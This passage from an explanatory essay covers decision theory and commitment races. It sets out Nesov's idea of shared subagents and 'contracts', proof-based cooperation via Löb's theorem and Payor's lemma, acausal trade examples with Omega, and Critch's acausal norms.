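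He writes A's commitment as A = P(C). After committing, A is a composite in which C makes certain choices and P determines how much those choices influence A's behavior. For instance, P might let C decide only how A divides a joint profit. C has to be able to reason about P without relying on observations that only the copy inside A has made. Otherwise the copy inside B couldn't take P into account, and the two copies would no longer be making one decision.

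This lets A influence B indirectly. A sets the terms on which C can act through A, rather than looking for the action that would push B in the direction A wants. C also acts through B, and it takes those terms into account.

Nesov thinks C should be small. He thinks most dead ends in this area come from giving subagents superpowers, and that the useful work is in coping with the limits of small ones. He makes the same criticism of work on *logical updatelessness*, which extends updatelessness to facts an agent could compute, such as a digit of pi. That work tends to treat a fact as unknown to the whole agent, or as unknown until a certain logical time. Nesov would let the larger agent contain the fact while some small subagent lacks it. The subagent could observe the fact later, or another subagent could compute it.

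In the repeated mugging, the agent could then know the digit while the part that decides whether to pay does not. Like staged updating, this does not settle when that part should learn the digit.

He extends the point to values, because he regards values as a kind of knowledge. A small enough subagent shouldn't be expected to know everything the larger agent cares about, and it should be ready to learn more. He says this would be true even if there were only one large agent and it had nobody to bargain with.

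### Copies that aren't identical

The two subagents don't have to be identical. A can build C_A and B can build C_B, as long as A and B design them to coordinate. Nesov refers here to results on the Prisoner's Dilemma in which the players are programs that can read each other's code before they move. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

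A program could cooperate only with exact copies of itself. Two copies will then cooperate safely, but an extra blank line in one of them makes both defect. A more flexible program searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. It defects against a program that always defects, because no such proof exists.

It is less obvious what happens when two of these proof-searching programs meet, since each seems to be waiting for the other. Write □X for "X is provable", and let A and B stand for the statements that each program cooperates. Then A is true exactly when □B is, and B is true exactly when □A is. The argument has three steps:

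1. Suppose that "A and B" is provable. Then A is provable and so is B.
2. Each program finds the proof about the other and cooperates, so "A and B" is true. This establishes that □(A and B) implies (A and B).
3. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, whenever a system can prove that □X implies X, it can also prove X. So "A and B" is provable, and both programs find the proofs they need and cooperate.

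The argument doesn't require the two programs to have the same code. They can be written in different languages and search for proofs in a different order, as long as they search far enough and use suitable proof systems. *Acausal normalcy* notes that proofs also have a practical advantage over simulations. If A simulates B while B simulates A, the nested simulations never end, but an argument built on Löb's theorem, or on a simpler result called Payor's lemma, can refer to itself without an infinite regress.

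Two large agents that could never fully follow each other's reasoning might therefore each build a small program of this kind and give it some influence. Nesov compares the programs to copies of an assurance contract, which binds each signatory only if the others sign too.

But the Prisoner's Dilemma is an easy case, because there is one obvious agreement. In the $100 example, a program that accepts no less than $67 for A and one that accepts no less than $50 for B can read each other's code perfectly and still have no deal to prove. Nesov acknowledges that it has been hard to say anything both meaningful and flexible about such programs in general, particularly when the agents have different values and are doing more than playing the Prisoner's Dilemma.

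### A race one level up

A participant who is apparently Soto objected to Ngo's claim about symmetric commitments. He wrote that assuming every agent will make only symmetric commitments means assuming there are no commitment races, when in reality agents could race over whether to restrict themselves this way. He said he had never completely understood Nesov's idea of a distant contract. He doubted that it could prevent coordination failures in general, though it might help agents that were "already sufficiently nice" to get started.

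The Chicken table illustrates his point if "swerve" means "build whichever C we would both consider neutral" and "drive on" means "build only a C that favors me". If B is willing to build a neutral C but would accept one biased toward A over nothing, A gains by committing to the biased one before B decides. If both do this, they build incompatible subagents and get no agreement.

Nesov replied that the central question is how different agents, or one agent in different situations, come to be coordinated. A contract describes what their coordination might look like once they have established it. If the contract is an agent, it can also keep its copies coordinated afterwards. He denied that this was about niceness. For example, he thinks we could understand a transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, as coordinated with the world, because training makes circuits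 in the network match patterns outside it. He also describes beliefs as contracts between a mind and the thing it studies. He considers control by expected consequences a special case of coordination, and thinks decision theories usually go wrong by staying too close to it.

This answers the remark about niceness, since nobody would say that a transformer and the world are coordinated because they are nice to each other. It doesn't answer the objection about races, because B might hold out for better terms, whereas the patterns that a transformer learns have no stake in how it represents them. Nesov's own equation allows this kind of bargaining, because A chooses P and could choose one that gives C influence only if C awards A two thirds of everything. He also says that C can act for both sides only after both have successfully built it, and Soto's race takes place before that.

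The shared subagent would still be worth having. Ngo's A and B had many small chances to cheat, and each could have started a new race. With C, they would need to agree only once, on which C to build and how much influence to give it. A small and legible C would also make that agreement easier to check. Moving away from consequentialism may help too, since Kokotajlo's races depend on agents choosing commitments for their effect on others. But an agent can stop doing this and still have a fixed idea of fairness that its counterpart rejects.

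The problem remains open. In April 2025 a LessWrong post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, argued that superintelligent agents needn't hurry. Each can think for as long as it likes, provided that it commits before it simulates the other. They can also limit the damage if their demands overlap. Suppose both sides demand 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, and then another half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. If x is the share that each ends up with, then

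x = 49 − ½(51 − x)

which gives x = 47. Each side loses a few points, and there is no war.

Within days the post's author found what might be a fatal flaw. An agent could turn itself into a "rock with an ultimatum", something so simple that nobody can negotiate with it. A commenter argued that refusing the rock's offer still makes sense, because it punishes the earlier decision to become a rock. Surviving copies don't name the commenter, so the argument can't be credited to Nesov. The author's concern was rocks that committed before they could have known how anyone would respond. Giving in only to those rocks seems to encourage nobody to become one, so it looks like the better policy, but then agents would benefit from becoming rocks early after all. The author saw one possible solution, which is that even a very complex agent may decide using simpler algorithms that a simpler mind might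 be able to imagine and be deterred by.

Other researchers are trying to reduce the harm from failed bargaining instead of preventing it. In April 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, published a research agenda on *safe Pareto improvements*. These are changes to how agents bargain that leave no party worse off than under the original arrangement, so agents might accept them even while they disagree about what is fair.

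## Contracts as small computations: Omega and the $1,000

Agents in a commitment race can usually observe each other or read each other's code. canaletto, in *canaletto's Shortform*, asked how a deal could work between agents that can do neither. (A shortform is a LessWrong page for brief posts. This user has also posted as Weightt An.) Suppose you want more of A but have an opportunity better suited to making B. You could still use it to make A, at half the efficiency. Somebody you will never meet wants B and has an opportunity suited to A. If a well-used opportunity yields one unit, your payoffs are:

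| | They make A | They make B |
|---|---|---|
| You make B | 1 | 0 |
| You make A | 1.5 | 0.5 |

You would both rather trade than not, but each of you gains half a unit by cheating, whatever the other does. So you should do your part only if this makes the other party sufficiently more likely to do theirs. Let p be the probability that they make A if you make B, and q the probability that they make A if you don't. Making B is worth p to you and making A is worth q + 0.5, so making B is better only if p − q is more than 0.5. It is hard to see what could make p that much higher than q when no signal passes between you.

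One of canaletto's ideas was to use the fact that large agents were once small. You might be able to understand a small agent well enough to see it commit to a deal, and then do your part. Once the agent has grown, it can look back, check that you did your part, and do its own part. But the agent would have to commit very early, while it is still small and may choose its commitments badly.

A reply, probably by Nesov, proposed contracts instead. The surviving copies of the exchange give no names or dates. The attribution relies on the earlier remark crediting Nesov with the idea of an "algorithm-contract", and on a comparison with circuits in neural networks that appears in both discussions. Another entry in the shortform treats a list from October 2012 as 14 years old, so the page was still getting new entries in 2026, but this doesn't date the exchange.

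### What counts as a contract

Nesov uses "contract" to mean a computation to which several agents give some influence before they know what it will decide. When they choose how much influence to give it, they may consider its general properties but not its particular decisions. The contract then works out what to do in each situation. The shared subagent he described to Ngo is a contract that is also an agent, but contracts can be much simpler.

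When people can communicate, they can state their contracts openly. Nesov's examples are laws, social norms, moral principles and deontological rules, which require or forbid a kind of action regardless of its consequences in the particular case. A rule against lying constrains only a small part of a person's behavior, but it does so in the same way for everybody who follows it. Nesov compares this with the way UDT coordinates one agent's behavior across possible situations. Advance commitment matters because somebody who checks each time whether lying would benefit them isn't following the rule, and others can't rely on them to be honest.

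Elsewhere in the shortform, canaletto describes something similar in monotheistic religion. Believers coordinate by acting as though they served the same immortal lord, whom nobody can threaten. They can pledge allegiance without leaving their town or even telling anyone. But the arrangement includes many doubtful claims about history and the world, and canaletto wonders whether people could build such a moral construct without them.

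### Omega in another region

The questioner still didn't understand how contracts applied to acausal trade, and offered a case. Late in the history of the universe, our civilisation is splitting into regions that can no longer affect each other. You learn that one region, which split off before you were born, contains an Omega that will donate $1,000,000 to charity if you burn $1,000, and only $1,000 if you don't. The questioner asked whether you should burn the money if you care about charity.

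Omega can't see what you do, so it has to predict you. Let r be the probability that its prediction is right, and suppose you would otherwise give your $1,000 to the same charity. The charity can then expect

Burn: 1,000,000r + 1,000(1 − r)

Give: 1,000r + 1,000,000(1 − r) + 1,000

Burning is better if r is above about 50.05%. With these stakes, Omega only has to do slightly better than a coin toss, whereas canaletto thought you would need high confidence that it works as described, perhaps because of its reputation. The calculation assumes that you may treat Omega's prediction as depending on your choice, which a causal decision theorist would deny.

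Nesov treats the known fact, which includes both Omega's offer and your knowledge of it, as the contract. You can conclude from this fact that you should burn the $1,000. Omega can use the same fact to work out that you will reach this conclusion, so it donates the million. You and Omega never exchange messages, and neither has to simulate the other's region in detail.

He concedes that the idea of a contract "doesn't seem very helpful here". It becomes more useful when the contract is more like an agent and has to examine a situation before deciding. He uses the example to show that a contract can be far simpler than the agents that follow it or the worlds they live in.

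The example makes the problem look easier than it is. A causal decision theorist could know the same fact about Omega and still keep the $1,000, and Omega would foresee that too. So you and Omega can use the fact to coordinate only if you draw the right conclusion from it and Omega can tell that you will. The shared computation therefore has to include a way of reasoning as well as the fact. The example also assumes you have already learned about Omega, which leaves out the problem of finding such a partner.

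### Whose computation is it?

canaletto considered a version closer to Nesov's proposal, in which a large, inscrutable agent builds a small, understandable one and gives it some power. This didn't seem to help, because the small agent is downstream of the large one. Deciding whether to trust its proposals would be as hard as dealing with its maker directly.

Nesov answered that the result of a computation doesn't depend on why somebody runs it. 23 + 17 is 40 whoever does the sum, even if they get it wrong. The large agent's reasons determine whether the small computation has any influence in a given situation, but not what its policy is. Yudkowsky's example of two calculators depends on the same premise, as does *Far Coordination*, a post about cooperation between parties too far apart to communicate.

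This is right about any particular computation, and it explains why small contracts are attractive. In another unsigned comment, probably his, Nesov says that agents can know a contract perfectly without knowing each other, or even themselves, perfectly. But a large agent also chooses *which* computation to run. If it wants the answer to be 50, it can add 23 and 27 instead. It might likewise look through a thousand contracts and give influence only to one that favors it. The agent's motives then don't change what the contract computes, but they explain why you are dealing with that contract and not a fairer one.

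The rule against looking at verdicts first would prevent this. A comment under *Who's afraid of acausal trades*, very likely also by Nesov though the copy has no name, gives a fuller version. You choose a contract according to your values, not the specific consequences of following it, which you usually won't know until everybody has signed. The contract's verdict can then depend on who signed, so each party still has some effect on the verdict for the others. However, a distant agent could break the rule, and you can't check whether it has.

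### Will anyone comply?

Next, canaletto objected by asking how you know that a "giant messy agent" will follow the contract, instead of laughing at you for wasting resources on it. When parties meet repeatedly, each can inspect what the other proposes, or the program the other sends to act for it, but agents in separate regions cannot do this.

Nesov's first answer is that you need to follow the contract, but you don't need to find out whether others do. The contract has to estimate who is following it, because the two sides share only what it can compute. It must do this updatelessly, ignoring even whether *you* are following it. He compares this to a veil of ignorance, the idea in political philosophy of choosing a society's rules without knowing what position you will have in it. The contract's values needn't match yours or anybody else's.

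He also denies that there is one particular giant agent to worry about. A contract applies to a whole class of possible followers and requires only the relevant information about that class. An assurance contract, for example, requires a rough count of the followers but not their identities.

Applied to the trade between A and B, Nesov's contracts replace a question about one unknowable agent with a question about how common a type of agent is. Suppose that a share f of your possible partners run the same contract as you, while the rest ignore it and keep their opportunities for themselves. If the contract recommends trading, you get one unit with probability f. If it doesn't, nobody trades and you get half a unit. So the contract should recommend trading if f is above a half, which is the earlier condition with f in place of p − q.

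The second question is probably easier, but somebody still has to answer it. An agent that ignores the contract gets f + 0.5, which is always 0.5 more than a follower gets. Followers can't exclude such agents because they never find out whom they are dealing with. If most agents in the class ignore the contract, it should recommend not trading, and coordination through it has failed even though nobody broke it.

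Nesov's last answer is that you should give influence to many useful contracts at once instead of depending on one, much as many circuits in a language model all affect the scores of possible next words. A mistaken estimate of f for one contract then does less harm. This doesn't help if the estimates are all wrong for the same reason, such as a general overestimate of how many agents follow contracts.

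### Finding the same contract

To use a contract, distant agents must first find the same one. Nesov says they can "probably" do this in algorithmic priors, perhaps the way deep learning finds circuits in training data. He doesn't elaborate. An algorithmic prior usually gives each program a weight that falls as the program gets longer, for example 2⁻ⁿ for a program of n bits. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction, uses a prior of this kind. Nesov calls it a very clean way of explaining an environment using computations, though it doesn't deal with decisions.

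Two agents that started from the same prior would have the same list of candidate contracts, with the short ones near the top. But the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Translating between two languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, which hardly matters for very long programs but could completely reorder the short ones that Nesov wants to use. The prior would also have to indicate which contracts have followers, and a short program isn't necessarily a popular one. Finally, the agents have to be able to run the contract, which Nesov regards as the practical difficulty. The contract must model possible situations in enough detail to be useful, while every potential partner must be able to follow its reasoning. His answer is that the contract needn't model every situation in full, because it controls only some aspects of behavior.

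The comparison with deep learning is weaker than it seems. A network finds useful circuits because training corrects it whenever its predictions are wrong, but an agent searching for contracts with another region never receives such a correction.

Critics commenting on *Who's afraid of acausal trades* make this point. The post imagines a historian who learns that a vanished civilisation valued apples in certain places and would donate $50 for each. One commenter replies that a real acausal partner leaves no records, so you can know only what you can deduce about it from your general picture of the universe. Civilisations that care about the apple might make up 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of the total or less, and half of those might want it removed. Another commenter compares the situation to Pascal's wager, which fails because any number of rival gods might reward or punish your faith.

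Nesov's approach has a reply to the problem of rival gods. A contract is supposed to take all its possible followers into account together, so demands for and against apples would mostly cancel out, leaving only general principles that very different agents have reason to want. But it is unclear how much such general principles could guide what you do.

### Can somebody exploit you?

Giving a contract influence before you see its verdict seems to invite abuse, because anyone could write one that looks impartial but benefits them. Nesov's definition limits the damage, since each contract controls only part of your behavior. An algorithmic prior might also help, because a clause that singles out a beneficiary makes the program longer, and 20 extra bits would reduce its weight by a factor of about a million. But a contract can be biased without naming anybody. "Give more to whoever committed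 first" is short, and it would restart the commitment race.

Even an honest contract may be a bad deal for some of the people who follow it. In a different entry, canaletto imagines that a mad scientist captures you and six friends and randomly assigns you roles in a trolley problem, with five people on the main track, one on the side track and one at the lever. You should all agree that whoever gets the lever will pull it, which cuts each person's chance of dying from 5/7 to 1/7. But if the scientist then announces that the friend in the brown shirt has a 50% chance of being on the side track, and the other roles remain random, that friend's chance of dying is 1/2 if the person at the lever pulls it and 5/12 if not. For everyone else, pulling cuts the risk from about 76% to about 8%.

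A contract that ignores who is wearing the brown shirt still recommends pulling the lever, though the friend wearing it would do better to refuse. As canaletto points out, defending the contract on the grounds that the scientist might have picked any of the seven requires knowing how likely that was and whether the others would have kept the agreement. The answer depends on the prior, a difficulty that *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* raises for updateless agents in general.

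### Critch's acausal norms

In *Acausal normalcy*, Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who has proved theorems about this kind of cooperation, shares Nesov's view that agreement doesn't require detailed simulations of the other side. He recommends that civilisations look for norms acceptable to a whole acausal society instead of trading with one partner at a time. He thinks moral philosophy has long been doing something roughly like this.

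He is more explicit than Nesov about how such reasoning could get started. Write x for "everyone follows the norm", with □ again meaning "is provable". Suppose it is provable that □(□x → x) implies x. In other words, everyone follows the norm if they can prove that a proof of universal compliance would be enough to produce it. Payor's lemma then gives x:

1. x implies (□x → x), by ordinary logic.
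2. So □x implies □(□x → x).
3. By assumption, □(□x → x) implies x.
4. Steps 2 and 3 together give □x → x.
5. Since step 4 is a proof, □(□x → x) holds.
6. Steps 3 and 5 give x.

But the assumption is already that everyone is disposed to follow the norm under the right conditions. The lemma shows how agents with this disposition can reach agreement, but not whether a distant agent has it. One reader of Critch's essay objected that without simulations you can cooperate only with agents whose decisions are already linked to yours, which may be a small group.

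Critch also suggests that the norms might include respect for boundaries, which he expects to be widely acceptable. For example, you should get someone's consent before entering their home, and aliens should get ours before visiting Earth. He thinks civilisations should take time to consider whether they want such norms to affect their judgment at all, since the norms probably allow for delay. This is more cautious than yielding influence in advance, though Nesov also allows an agent to examine a contract's general properties first. Critch doesn't think the norms are compelling enough for AI systems to discover and obey them automatically, so he doesn't claim to have solved compliance either.

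Nesov's replies did not persuade canaletto, who ended the exchange by calling them too abstract. In canaletto's view, a general theory should grow out of particular cases that it neatly resolves, whereas Nesov's way of thinking was "kind of unmoored from particulars". The complaint is fair, since canaletto had supplied two numerical cases, and Nesov conceded that contracts add little to the Omega case and never worked through the trade between A and B.
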